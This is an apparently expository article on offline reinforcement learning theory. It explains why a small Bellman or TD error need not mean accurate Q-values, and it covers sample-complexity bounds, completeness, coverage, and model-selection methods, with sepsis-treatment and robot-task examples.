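$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) - \mathcal{E}_{\min} \le c\left(R_{\mathcal{F}} + R_V + H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is an unspecified constant. $R_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the sets $\mathcal{F}_h$, summed over the steps, and $R_V$ is the same sum for the state values that the candidates imply. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise.

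The Rademacher complexity of a function class measures how well its functions can match random labels. Each of $n$ recorded state-action pairs gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and each function's score is the average product of its output and the label. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over many rounds of coin tosses and many samples of $n$ pairs.

Suppose outputs may range from −20 to 20. If the class contains only constants, the best score is 20 times the distance of the average label from zero, which averages 10 for three pairs and about 0.9 for 300, because a single number fits random labels less well as the sample grows. If the class is a table with a free entry for every pair, and no pair appears twice, the best function outputs 20 wherever the label is +1 and −20 wherever it is −1. It scores 20 however many pairs there are, so the guarantee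 never becomes informative. A neural network that can fit arbitrary labels has the same problem. Some of these networks still predict well on new data, so an uninformative bound does not prove that a model will fail.

Duan and colleagues work out a case between these extremes, in which the Q-function is a weighted sum of $d$ features, numbers computed from the state and action. If the weights and features are bounded, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most $H\sqrt{2d/n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of transitions per step. For 50 features and 20 steps, this bound is 8.9 with 500 transitions per step and 2 with 10,000.

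The double-sample guarantee compares the chosen function with the best one in the class, so it holds even if every candidate is far from $Q^*$. It also holds regardless of how the data were collected. It is very close to the guarantee for ordinary regression, in sharp contrast to the single-sample case.

### What one next state cannot settle

Duan and colleagues prove that nothing comparable is possible when each decision has one recorded next state. For any algorithm and any number $S$ of states, they construct a problem with one action and two candidate functions in which the expected excess of the algorithm's Bellman error over the better candidate's is at least of order

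$$\min\left\{1, \frac{\sqrt{S}}{n}\right\}$$

A class with only two candidates has very small Rademacher complexity, but the number of states still determines the difficulty.

A hospital ward can illustrate the construction. Each patient arrives in one of $S$ equally likely conditions and then shows two readings, temperature and pulse, each normal or abnormal. One candidate function assigns the result a value of 1 if the temperature is normal. The other assigns it a value of 1 if the readings are both normal or both abnormal. Both candidates assign every arriving condition a value of one half.

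There are also two possible worlds. In the first, a patient's condition slightly changes the odds of a normal temperature, raising them for a random half of the conditions and lowering them for the rest. The candidate that uses temperature then wrongly assigns one half to every condition, and the other candidate is right. In the second world, the condition instead changes the odds that the readings agree, and the candidate that uses temperature is right. If each condition appears in the record only once, the increases and decreases cancel and all four combinations of readings turn up equally often in both worlds, so no algorithm can tell which candidate has the lower Bellman error.

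Two patients with the same condition do provide information, because in the temperature world their temperatures match slightly more often than chance. If the condition changes the odds by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the excess of matches is of order $\varepsilon^2$, and detecting it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ such pairs. A record of $n$ patients contains about $n^2/2S$ of these pairs, so $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{S}/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm still needs double samples, which the record contains only when patients happen to share a condition.

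Reducing each of the 38 measurements that Sun and Tang used for sepsis to high or low gives about 275 billion states, the square root of which is about 524,000. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is still at its maximum with 10,000 transitions, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 52 million. Real patients are an easier case because similar readings usually mean similar prospects, whereas the states in the construction have nothing in common. The lower bound shows that an algorithm must rely on some such regularity, but it does not show that real patient data lack it.

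A stronger version of the result holds even when the data come from exactly the distribution that the only available policy produces, and the algorithm knows that distribution. So neither missing treatments nor a shift away from the doctors' habits can explain the difficulty in this setting.

Both candidates misvalue the final readings by equal amounts, so neither is the right answer. The trouble can persist even when the class contains the right answer, a condition theorists call realizability. Che restates a 2022 theorem by Foster and colleagues showing that, in some problems, the required number of transitions grows with the cube root of the number of states, even if the class contains the Q-function of every policy and the data cover everything that any policy could visit.

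### Completeness

A stronger condition, Bellman completeness, does suffice when coverage is also good. It requires the Bellman backup of every function in the class to be in the class too. This matters for fitted Q-iteration because each regression targets the backup of the last fitted function, which could be any member of the class. If that backup is outside the class, the regression cannot fit it exactly, however many transitions the dataset contains.

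Under this assumption Duan and colleagues recover a guarantee of the familiar kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the output of fitted Q-iteration satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le c\left(R_{\mathcal{F}} + H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(H/\delta)}{n}}\right) + \epsilon$$

$R_{\mathcal{F}}$ is again the Rademacher complexity of the candidates, summed over the steps. $\epsilon$ measures how far the class falls short of completeness. It is the mean squared distance from a function's backup to the nearest candidate, for the function where this distance is largest. More data shrink everything in the bound except $\epsilon$.

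An example shows what a shortfall can do. Let state A always lead to state B, and B always back to itself, with no rewards anywhere, so that the true values are both zero. Let the class consist of functions that give A the value $w$ and B the value $2w$. It contains the truth, at $w = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the backup of such a function is $1.8w$ for both states, and no member of the class has equal values except the zero function. If the data show both states equally often, the least-squares fit to the two targets is

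$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 \times 1.8w + 2 \times 1.8w}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.08w$$

The error grows by 8% each round, so after a hundred rounds it is about 2,200 times its initial size. This happens even with no noise, no missing states and unlimited data. Jiang and Xie trace this kind of divergence to a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, and note that practitioners often see deep reinforcement learning diverge too.

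In the same example, a class containing only the zero function is complete, since the backup of zero is zero. Adding the function with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness, because its backup, with values 1.8 and 1.8, is not in the class. If fitted Q-iteration starts from the new function, the regression selects it at every iteration, because it is closer to the targets than zero is. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls completeness non-monotone because one extra function can break it, though learning with the larger class should hardly be harder.

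In supervised learning, a model that is too simple can be replaced with a richer one, but Jiang and Xie point out that in offline reinforcement learning the richer class may violate completeness more badly. A table with an entry for every state-action pair satisfies completeness, because every Bellman backup is also a table. But a table has the highest Rademacher complexity of any class, so a designer with few transitions needs a small class that is closed under backups.

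The structure of the problem can sometimes guarantee Bellman completeness. In a linear Markov decision process, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of known features of the current state and action. The backup of any function is then a weighted sum of the same features, so the linear class is complete. Nobody has such a proof for a neural network trained on hospital records. A violation is also hard to detect from the data, because the distance from a backup to the class is a squared Bellman error, which is obscured by the noise of single sampled next states.

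### A fitted substitute for the second sample

Completeness can also rescue Bellman residual minimisation. The variance that spoils the method equals the lowest mean squared error with which any function could predict a candidate's targets. One can therefore fit a helper function $g$ to the targets of each candidate $f$ and subtract the helper's error from the candidate's:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \left[\hat L(f, f) - \hat L(g, f)\right]$$

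where $\hat L(g, f)$ is the average squared error of $g$ on the targets that $f$ supplies. Jiang and Xie credit this minimax method to Antos and colleagues (2008). In the 10-or-0 example with unlimited data, the helper for the shrunken values has an error of 2.23 and the helper for the correct values has 7.29. Subtracting them leaves 1.80 and 0, as double sampling does.

This method still requires a form of completeness, because the helper class $\mathcal{G}$ must contain the backup of every candidate, but the candidate class no longer has to contain its own backups. Duan and colleagues prove a bound for this method too, which includes the sum of the Rademacher complexities of the two classes.

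That extra term matters on a small dataset because the helper also overfits. After three visits to a state-action pair, the average squared error around the fitted mean is 4.86, while the true variance is 7.29, so the correction is a third too small. If the helper is a table and every pair appears once, it matches every target exactly, the correction is zero, and the algorithm minimises the uncorrected TD error.

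Reusing the same data in every round also makes each round's regression target depend on the data used to fit it. Duan and colleagues avoid this by assuming separate samples for each round. Jiang and Xie describe the usual answer, which is to prove that the regression is accurate for every target function in the class at once, including whichever one the last round produced. For a finite class, this loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, and squaring the size of the class only doubles that logarithm.

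### From Bellman error to lost reward

A hospital cares about patients' outcomes, and a small Bellman error is useful only if it leads to good treatment decisions. The loss of a policy is the expected total reward of the best policy minus its own. Duan and colleagues bound the loss of the policy $\pi_f$ that always picks the action with the highest value under $f$:

$$\text{loss}(\pi_f) \le 2H\sqrt{C \cdot \mathcal{E}(f)}$$

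The concentrability coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and state-action pairs, between the probability that the policy reaches the pair at that step and the probability of the pair in the data. If $C = 10$, no policy visits any pair more than ten times as often as it appears in the data.

Suppose a Q-function overrates one treatment by 10 and is exact about everything else, and that the treatment makes up one in a thousand of the recorded decisions. The mean squared Bellman error is only 100/1,000 = 0.1, but a policy that always gives the treatment meets the error of 10 at every decision. This policy chooses the treatment 1,000 times as often as the data do, so the ratio $C$ is 1,000, and $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1} = 10$ matches that error. If the data never include the treatment, $C$ is infinite, and a small Bellman error on the data does not limit the error in the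 values.

A small concentrability coefficient can be impossible to achieve even for someone who designs the data collection. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each action leads to a new branch and branches never meet. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has about a million end points. Any dataset must divide its probability among them, so at least one gets a millionth or less, even though some policy always reaches it.

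Problems whose branches rejoin are easier. For any problem with low-rank dynamics, including linear Markov decision processes, at least one data distribution keeps the coefficient below the number of actions times the number of features, which is 1,250 for 25 treatments and 50 features. A hospital's data come from its doctors' decisions, and their distribution may not satisfy this bound.

### One set of numbers

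For 20 steps, 50 linear features, an exactly complete class ($\epsilon = 0$) and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the bound above is $4{,}979/\sqrt{n}$ if the unstated constant $c$ is 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 250 billion transitions for each step.

Duan and colleagues also prove a sharper bound. Their refinement, local Rademacher complexity, counts only the functions close to the best one, because functions that are far off reveal themselves quickly and do not compete for long. With exact completeness and linear features, it becomes

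$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le \frac{H^2\left(2d + \log(H/\delta)\right)}{n} \approx \frac{42{,}400}{n}$$

An error of 0.01 now takes about 4.2 million transitions per step, or 85 million in all. With a concentrability coefficient of 10, the bound on the loss turns these errors into rewards, where the most that any policy can earn or lose is 20:

| Transitions per step | Bound on the mean squared Bellman error | Bound on the loss |
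|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.5 | 368 (no information) |
| 1.7 million | 0.025 | 20 |
| 4.2 million | 0.01 | 12.6 |
| 170 million | 0.00025 | 2 |

Even with 4.2 million transitions per step and every assumption satisfied, the guarantee allows a policy that loses 12.6 of 20 points. With fewer than 1.7 million transitions per step, the allowed loss is all 20 points.

Even a coefficient of 10 is optimistic for the sepsis problem. If all patients start in the same state and there are 25 treatments, at least one treatment has a probability of 4% or less in the data at the first step, so the policy that always chooses it reaches a ratio of 25 or more. With a coefficient of 25, a Bellman error of 0.01 gives a bound of 20.

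### What such bounds are good for

The table gives worst-case results, so it doesn't predict how many patients a study needs. As Che explains, an upper bound of this kind guarantees that one algorithm will solve every problem that meets the conditions, including the hardest, and most problems are easier. Setting the constant to 1 was also arbitrary.

The way the bounds scale is more trustworthy than their size. Combining the two results for the linear class gives

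$$\text{loss} \le 2H^2\sqrt{\frac{C\left(2d + \log(H/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

Having four times as many patients halves the upper bound on the loss. A dataset that covers the relevant treatments four times as well also halves it, and may be easier to find. The number of steps, $H$, has a stronger effect. If a hospital reviews patients every two hours instead of every four, $H$ doubles while the number of patients contributing data to each step stays the same, and the bound roughly doubles as a share of the maximum reward.

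The bounds also show which problems more data will solve. Che notes that when the function class cannot represent the targets, the resulting bias remains however large the dataset grows, unlike the noise from random transitions. A team whose Q-function remains poor as records accumulate has reason to suspect $\epsilon$ or $C$, and a larger sample of the same decisions would fix neither.

Lower bounds, unlike upper bounds, apply to every algorithm. If a lower bound matches an upper bound, no method can do better in the worst case without a further assumption or a richer kind of data.

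### Which assumptions newer results relax

Recent theory has mostly tried to weaken the two demanding conditions, completeness and coverage of all policies. Keeping whole trajectories is one substitute for completeness. Che's survey includes a 2024 theorem of this kind by Tkachuk and colleagues, for linear classes that contain the Q-function of every policy. Foster and colleagues showed that learning from separate transitions can be hopeless in this setting. In the hopeless cases, the data include states that no policy could reach, and the algorithm cannot recognise them. Complete trajectories contain no such states. They also let an algorithm add up several recorded rewards before it bootstraps, which skips steps at which the class cannot represent the target.

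The guarantee requires on the order of $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories for a loss of $\varepsilon$. With $H = 20$ steps, $d = 50$ features, a coefficient $C = 10$ and a loss of $\varepsilon = 2$, that comes to about $2 \times 10^{19}$ trajectories. Theorists call this efficient because it grows polynomially, but efficiency in this sense offers little assurance to someone with a few thousand records.

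Other methods avoid assuming completeness, but they need stronger assumptions elsewhere or give weaker guarantees. A tournament procedure by Xie and Jiang requires only that the function class contain $Q^*$, but according to Duan and colleagues it needs stronger coverage and converges more slowly. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) proves guarantees without completeness for calibration, which corrects value estimates and is a more modest aim than learning the best policy. Its bound for refining the estimates with TD targets still contains a term for the failure of completeness.

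The coverage assumption has proved easier to relax. Jiang and Xie explain how pessimism removes the need to cover every policy. The algorithm keeps all the Q-functions whose estimated Bellman error is small, scores each policy by the lowest value they give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. A policy that the data barely cover gets a low score because at least one of those Q-functions gives it a low value. The algorithm can then compete with any policy that the data cover, and $C$ refers to that policy alone, so it is 1 for the doctors' own policy.

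The result depends on a function class that contains the Q-function of every policy under consideration. Methods like fitted Q-iteration assume only that the class contains $Q^*$ and is complete. Researchers had asked whether those assumptions are enough when the data cover only the best policy, and Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^*$-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that they are not. Their counterexample has four candidate functions. The first decision leads to one of two large groups of states, which have the same value if every later action is optimal. In one group, the data include the right final action. In the other, the right action is one of two that the data never include.

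The learner can know the values almost exactly and still not know which first decision is safe. It can find out by detecting a small difference $\Delta$ in the immediate rewards, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ transitions, or by seeing the same intermediate state twice, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$ transitions. The single-sample lower bound also depends on such repeated states, but here they affect the choice of a policy.

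Liu and colleagues then identify conditions that make the choice possible, including a clear gap between the best and second-best actions in every state and a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. With the penalty, they reduce the number of transitions needed from the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so aiming for a tenth of the loss requires a hundred times as much data instead of ten thousand times.

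Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, relax the requirements on the data instead. Many records contain only a final result, such as whether the patient recovered, and no rewards for individual steps. Their algorithm estimates the missing rewards from the final results and chooses its policy pessimistically. Up to logarithmic factors, its loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ trajectories, where the coverage coefficient $C$ concerns only the best policy. The loss depends on steps, coverage and sample size in the same way as in the linear example above, even though the algorithm has no per-step rewards.

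They also prove a matching lower bound, in a problem with two actions and deterministic transitions, so no algorithm can improve the rate for data of this kind. The upper bound still assumes completeness, now for every candidate reward function. The method uses a fitted helper function to remove the noise in the targets, because the data include only one next state for each transition. The result covers outcomes that add up over the steps. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$ for $H$ steps, or about a million when $H = 20$.

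## How a Q-function can fit every recorded transition and still be wrong

A low TD error can mislead even when outcomes are not random. Suppose the environment and the policy are both deterministic. The targets then contain no noise, so the TD error equals the Bellman error and double sampling is unnecessary. Even if training reduces the TD error to zero on every recorded transition, the values can still be wrong by any amount.

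*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* gives two reasons. Errors in the Q-values at successive steps can cancel in the TD error, and the dataset can lack the transitions that would reveal them. The paper studies policy evaluation, which means estimating the Q-function $Q^\pi$ of one fixed policy, the target policy.

### From value error to Bellman error

The value error is the difference between the estimated and true values, $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. Let $\mathcal{B}^\pi$ be the Bellman backup for the target policy, which uses that policy's next action instead of the best one. We write the Bellman error as $\epsilon = Q - \mathcal{B}^\pi Q$, so it is positive when the estimate is above its target.

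Substituting $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ into the backup adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$ to $\mathcal{B}^\pi Q^\pi$. Since $Q^\pi$ equals its own backup, the true values drop out:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman error is the value error at one pair minus the discounted value error at the next. Applying the equation again at the next pair, and so on along the path that the policy follows, gives

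$$\Delta(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\epsilon(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\epsilon(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\epsilon(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right]$$

An estimate is therefore exact if the Bellman error is zero at every state-action pair the policy will visit. Because the errors are summed, many small Bellman errors of the same sign can add up to a large value error.

### Errors that cancel

With a discount factor of 0.99, three sets of estimates show the effect:

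| Error in the estimates | Average absolute value error | Average absolute Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 too high everywhere | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 too high or too low, at random | 1 | 1 |
| 100 too high everywhere | 100 | 1 |

The first two are equally inaccurate, but their Bellman errors differ by a factor of 100. The last two have the same Bellman error, but one is 100 times less accurate.

A Q-function for sepsis that overrated every situation by 20 points out of 100 would have a Bellman error of only 0.2 at most steps. At the last step of a stay, the target is the reward alone, so the error would be the full 20 points. In a 20-step stay, one transition in twenty would reveal the bias, and in longer stays the share would be smaller.

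The equations also imply that if the average absolute Bellman error is $C$, the average absolute value error lies between $C/(1+\gamma)$ and $C/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, the range is about 0.5 to 100. The lower end occurs when the value error changes sign at every step, and the upper end when it is constant.

These averages must be taken over a stationary distribution, one that stays the same when the policy takes another step. The paper states the result for the discounted distribution of pairs that the policy visits from its starting states, but that distribution need not be stationary. If the Bellman error is zero for the first 300 steps and constant afterwards, the average value error under that distribution is 400 times the average Bellman error. The same limits on the largest errors do not require a stationary distribution.

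To see whether cancellation occurs in practice, the experimenters recorded one run of 1,000 transitions by the target policy in each of five simulated robot tasks. Every pair that mattered was in the data. They compared Bellman residual minimisation, the Monte Carlo method and fitted Q-evaluation, which is fitted Q-iteration with the target policy's next action in place of the best one. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the results were:

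| Method | Average absolute Bellman error | Average absolute value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1 |

Ranking the three methods by Bellman error gave exactly the wrong order. The order was also reversed in the Hopper task, with a ratio of 77 for residual minimisation, but in the Ant task the two errors gave the same ranking. A low Bellman error is therefore only weak evidence of whether a Q-function is accurate.

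Measuring the Bellman error over more steps makes a constant bias easier to detect. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, combine the usual Bellman error with a two-step version, which adds up two rewards before it bootstraps. For estimates that are 100 too high everywhere, the two-step error is 1.99 instead of 1, so the worst-case ratio of value error to Bellman error falls from 100 to about 50. The two-step error has higher variance, because correcting for the behaviour policy takes a product of two probability ratios.

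### A next pair that the data lack

Cancellation leaves a small Bellman error behind. When the data are incomplete, the error can be exactly zero on every recorded transition.

Take again the two states without rewards on which fitted Q-iteration diverged. The first leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and both true values are 0. The discount factor is still 0.9, but the dataset now contains only the step from the first state to the second, so its TD error depends on two estimates, and nothing else constrains the second one:

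| Estimate for first state | Estimate for second state | TD error on the record | Value error at the recorded pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| 0 | −100 | −90 | 0 |

Any two values in the ratio 9 to 10 fit the recorded data perfectly, so infinitely many wrong Q-functions satisfy the Bellman equation on that data. In the last row, the recorded state-action pair has the correct value, but its TD error is large because the estimate for the other state is wrong.

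The whole error comes from the missing transition. With estimates of 90 and 100, the Bellman error in the second state is 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10. The policy stays in that state at every later step, so the error in the first state's estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 + … = 90. If the dataset included the missing transition, zero would be the only solution.

The paper proves that, in general, if the target policy can get from a recorded state-action pair to one missing from the dataset, then some Q-function has zero Bellman error on all the data but a non-zero value error at a recorded pair. The paper concludes that any score computed from an incomplete dataset must fail in some cases.

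Small datasets miss more state-action pairs, but more data alone does not solve the problem. The temporal-difference target uses the value of the next state paired with the action that the target policy would take there. Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate a policy that gives less fluid than its doctors do. Its files record what happened after each of the doctors' decisions, but if the doctors gave more fluid at the next step than the policy would, the pair with the policy's dose may be missing however many patients the files cover.

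### Two ways to train on the same transitions

The paper's main experiment created such gaps deliberately. Its five tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and have continuous actions and deterministic dynamics. The target policy came from a reinforcement learning agent trained for three million steps. At noise level 0.5, the experimenters replaced the policy's action with a random action half the time and otherwise added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, where actions range from −1 to 1. As a result, hardly any recorded action matched the target policy's choice.

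Each dataset had a million transitions. The experimenters trained identical networks on them with residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation, using a discount factor of 0.99. To measure the true values, they reset the simulator to a given state and action and ran the target policy for 1,000 steps. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error, and the average absolute value error as a fraction of the average true value in that task.

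| Task and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
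| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At noise 0.5 in HalfCheetah, residual minimisation's Bellman error was about 1,600 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was twice as large. In Humanoid, its value error was six times as large. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks.

The columns use different units, which hides how large the mismatch is. True values in HalfCheetah average about 1,400, so a value error of 0.50 is nearly 700 points. The corresponding Bellman error is typically 0.3, the square root of 0.09. The value error is therefore over 2,000 times the Bellman error, whereas the limit for data from the target policy itself is 100.

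Residual minimisation tended to produce estimates closer to the value of the noisy behaviour policy than to that of the target policy it was meant to evaluate. When the experimenters replaced the expert target policy with a much weaker one, the estimates on the noisiest datasets did not change. A hospital that used such a method to compare two treatment policies might give them equal scores because the method was largely insensitive to the difference between them.

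Fitted Q-evaluation diverged on several HalfCheetah runs at noise 0.1 and 0.2, and the experimenters removed those runs before computing the averages. Removing them makes fitted Q-evaluation look better than it was, but it doesn't undermine their main point that a low Bellman error can accompany bad values.

### Why freezing the target helps

Suppose training in the two-state example starts with an estimate of 90 for the first state and 50 for the second, so the TD error is 0.9 × 50 − 90 = −45. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the second estimate at 50 and lowers the first to 45. Residual minimisation, using gradient descent on a table, lowers the first estimate to about 65 and raises the second to about 72, which also makes the TD error zero. This moves the second estimate further from its true value without any evidence about that state.

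Freezing the target does not always give more accurate estimates. From initial estimates of 0 and 100, fitted Q-evaluation ends at 90 and 100, while residual minimisation ends at about 50 and 55, which is closer to the truth. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites small examples by Scherrer, with linear functions, in which either kind of method can do better. The outcome depends on how accurate the initial estimates for unrecorded pairs were.

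In a neural network, generalisation can improve those estimates during training. Suppose the network's estimate for the second state is always $c$ times its estimate for the first. Each round of fitted Q-evaluation then multiplies the first estimate by $0.9c$. If the network gives both states the same estimate ($c = 1$), an initial error of 90 shrinks to 81, then 73, and approaches zero, although the dataset contains no transition from the second state. If $c$ exceeds 1.11, the error grows with each round.

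The paper proves a condition of this kind for any dataset. If the regression fits its targets exactly, and the discount factor times the average error at the next pairs is smaller than the largest value error on the recorded pairs, a round reduces that largest error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average error at the next pairs can exceed the largest recorded error by at most about 1%. Fitted Q-evaluation therefore depends on generalisation during training, when the network's features may still be poor. The paper suggests that this makes the method sensitive to its settings.

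Residual minimisation can spoil useful generalisation. If the network gives a sensible estimate for an unrecorded action, but that estimate leaves a TD error, the algorithm can change the estimate until the error disappears. As Biswas and colleagues point out, residual minimisation does avoid the runaway growth described above. However, a wrong answer may be harder to notice when the method settles on it than when the values visibly explode.

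### When the data come from the policy itself

The Bellman error is still a usable training objective on data from the target policy. Summing it along the policy's path shows that the average absolute value error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average absolute Bellman error, so the values are correct if the Bellman error is zero everywhere on the path. In experiments without noise, residual minimisation reached a value error of 0.03 in HalfCheetah, the same as fitted Q-evaluation.

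A separate test measured whether functions from the same algorithm with lower Bellman errors also had lower value errors. On held-out data from the target policy, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.99 for residual minimisation, depending on the task. For fitted Q-evaluation it was 0.72 to 0.81 in four tasks and only 0.11 in Humanoid, after the experimenters had dropped the 30% of functions with the highest Bellman errors. On data with noise of just 0.1, the correlation for residual minimisation was negative in every task, between −0.46 and −0.83, so functions with lower Bellman errors tended to have higher value errors.

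This defence of the Bellman error applies when a hospital evaluates its doctors' existing habits, for which it has the right data. It has no such data for a new treatment policy until someone tries it. A small trial could provide some, and *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* proposes a way to use it. The method starts with a value function that may be biased, a large old dataset and a few transitions from the new policy. It trains a model to predict the value function's TD errors on the new transitions, sorts the old states into groups by predicted error and adds one correction to each group. This reduced the starting function's error in a synthetic problem, a customer-management simulator and three robot tasks.

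### Choosing among trained Q-functions

Offline training produces many candidate Q-functions from different algorithms, settings and stopping points, and choosing the one with the lowest squared TD error on held-out transitions is unreliable. The variance of the targets distorts the comparison when the environment is random, and cancelling errors and missing state-action pairs distort it even when the environment is deterministic. Holding out data does not help, because the held-out transitions come from the same behaviour policy and have the same gaps. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises is not a better score either. In the robot tasks, it correlated with value error about as strongly as the Bellman error did.

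Within a year, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that earlier failures came from poor estimates of the Bellman error, data with too little variety, and candidates that were all bad. They prove that if every state-action pair has probability at least $\psi$ in the data, the value error is at most $1/(\sqrt{\psi}(1-\gamma))$ times the Bellman error, with both measured as root mean squares. For 250 equally common pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is about 1,600. With good coverage, a candidate with zero Bellman error must therefore have the right values, but the bound is informative only if the Bellman error is tiny.

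Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation, fits a helper function for each candidate, as the minimax method does, and measures how far the candidate is from it on held-out data. An ordinary validation set can tune the helper, since its targets are fixed. On 12 datasets from four Atari video games, with 12.5 million transitions each, they scored the five policies that each criterion ranked highest, where 100% means the best five available:

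| Criterion | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

The squared TD error did better than its reputation suggests. It beat fitted Q-evaluation in three games, although the experimenters ran fitted Q-evaluation on only one dataset per game. It also did well on a bicycle-balancing task with little randomness. It did badly on a noisy simulated mobile-health problem with 30 patients and 25 steps each, which is much closer to a small medical dataset.

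The choice of candidate Q-functions mattered as much as the selection criterion. In a four-state toy problem, the experimenters considered only the Q-functions with high Bellman errors and selected the one with the lowest true Bellman error. Its policy earned 0.185, while the best policy in that group earned 0.953. The Bellman error was a good selection criterion only when the candidates included some with a very low error.

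In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) multiply the optimal Q-function by 100 to show that a good Q-function can have a large Bellman error. The best action in every state stays the same, so the policy is still optimal, but without discounting the Bellman error is now 99 times the expected reward. A slightly noisy copy of the optimal function has a far lower error and may choose worse actions. A function that is close to zero everywhere can also be wrong and have a low error, since its Bellman error is no larger than the rewards. On the Atari game Breakout, their own selection method, which estimates Bellman errors by regression, tended to pick networks with little training, and they attribute this to those networks' small values.

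Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used a million Atari transitions, half for training and half for selection, and neither their method nor fitted Q-evaluation consistently beat a random choice. Zitovsky and colleagues' more encouraging result is compatible with this, because they had over twelve times as much data and their candidates included deeper networks with low Bellman errors. The less encouraging result is more relevant to anyone with a small dataset. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues had more success on two simple control tasks and their noisy variants, where they used fitted Q-evaluation to shortlist ten policies and then chose the one with the lowest estimated Bellman error.

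### Testing candidates against each other

More recent methods use the TD error without squaring the individual TD errors. They multiply each one by the output of a critic, a function of the state and action, and average the products. For a correct Q-function, this average should be zero for every critic. No variance term appears, because the noise in the targets averages out before anything is squared.

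The best critic would be the value error itself. Of the two functions with equal Bellman errors, one is 100 too high everywhere and the other is off by 1 at random. Multiplying each Bellman error by the value error at the same pair gives an average of 100 × 1 = 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so the product distinguishes them where the squared Bellman error does not. The value error is unknown, so *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) uses the difference between two candidates in its place. If one candidate is close to the truth, this difference is close to the other's value error. Each candidate's score is its worst result against any other candidate, less a penalty that limits the influence of bad candidates.

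They tested this on a benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, which takes its candidates from versions of the Hopper robot with altered gravity or noise. That earlier work also introduced a tournament, with the candidate functions themselves as critics. The second benchmark, DeepOPE, uses networks trained by fitted Q-evaluation in four robot tasks. Each criterion had 3,200 held-out transitions, and the numbers are average errors in the predicted value of the policy:

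| Benchmark | Squared TD error | Earlier tournament | Pairwise differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, main settings | 6.75 | 2.46 | 1.78 |
| Hopper, poor coverage | 12.02 | 6.50 | 5.26 |
| Hopper, five candidates | 2.56 | 1.89 | 1.25 |
| DeepOPE | 0.733 | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Squared TD error performed worst in every row. The DeepOPE figures are fractions of the gap between the best and worst reference policies. Even the better criteria were off by about 60% of that gap, which is too much to rank policies that are at all similar.

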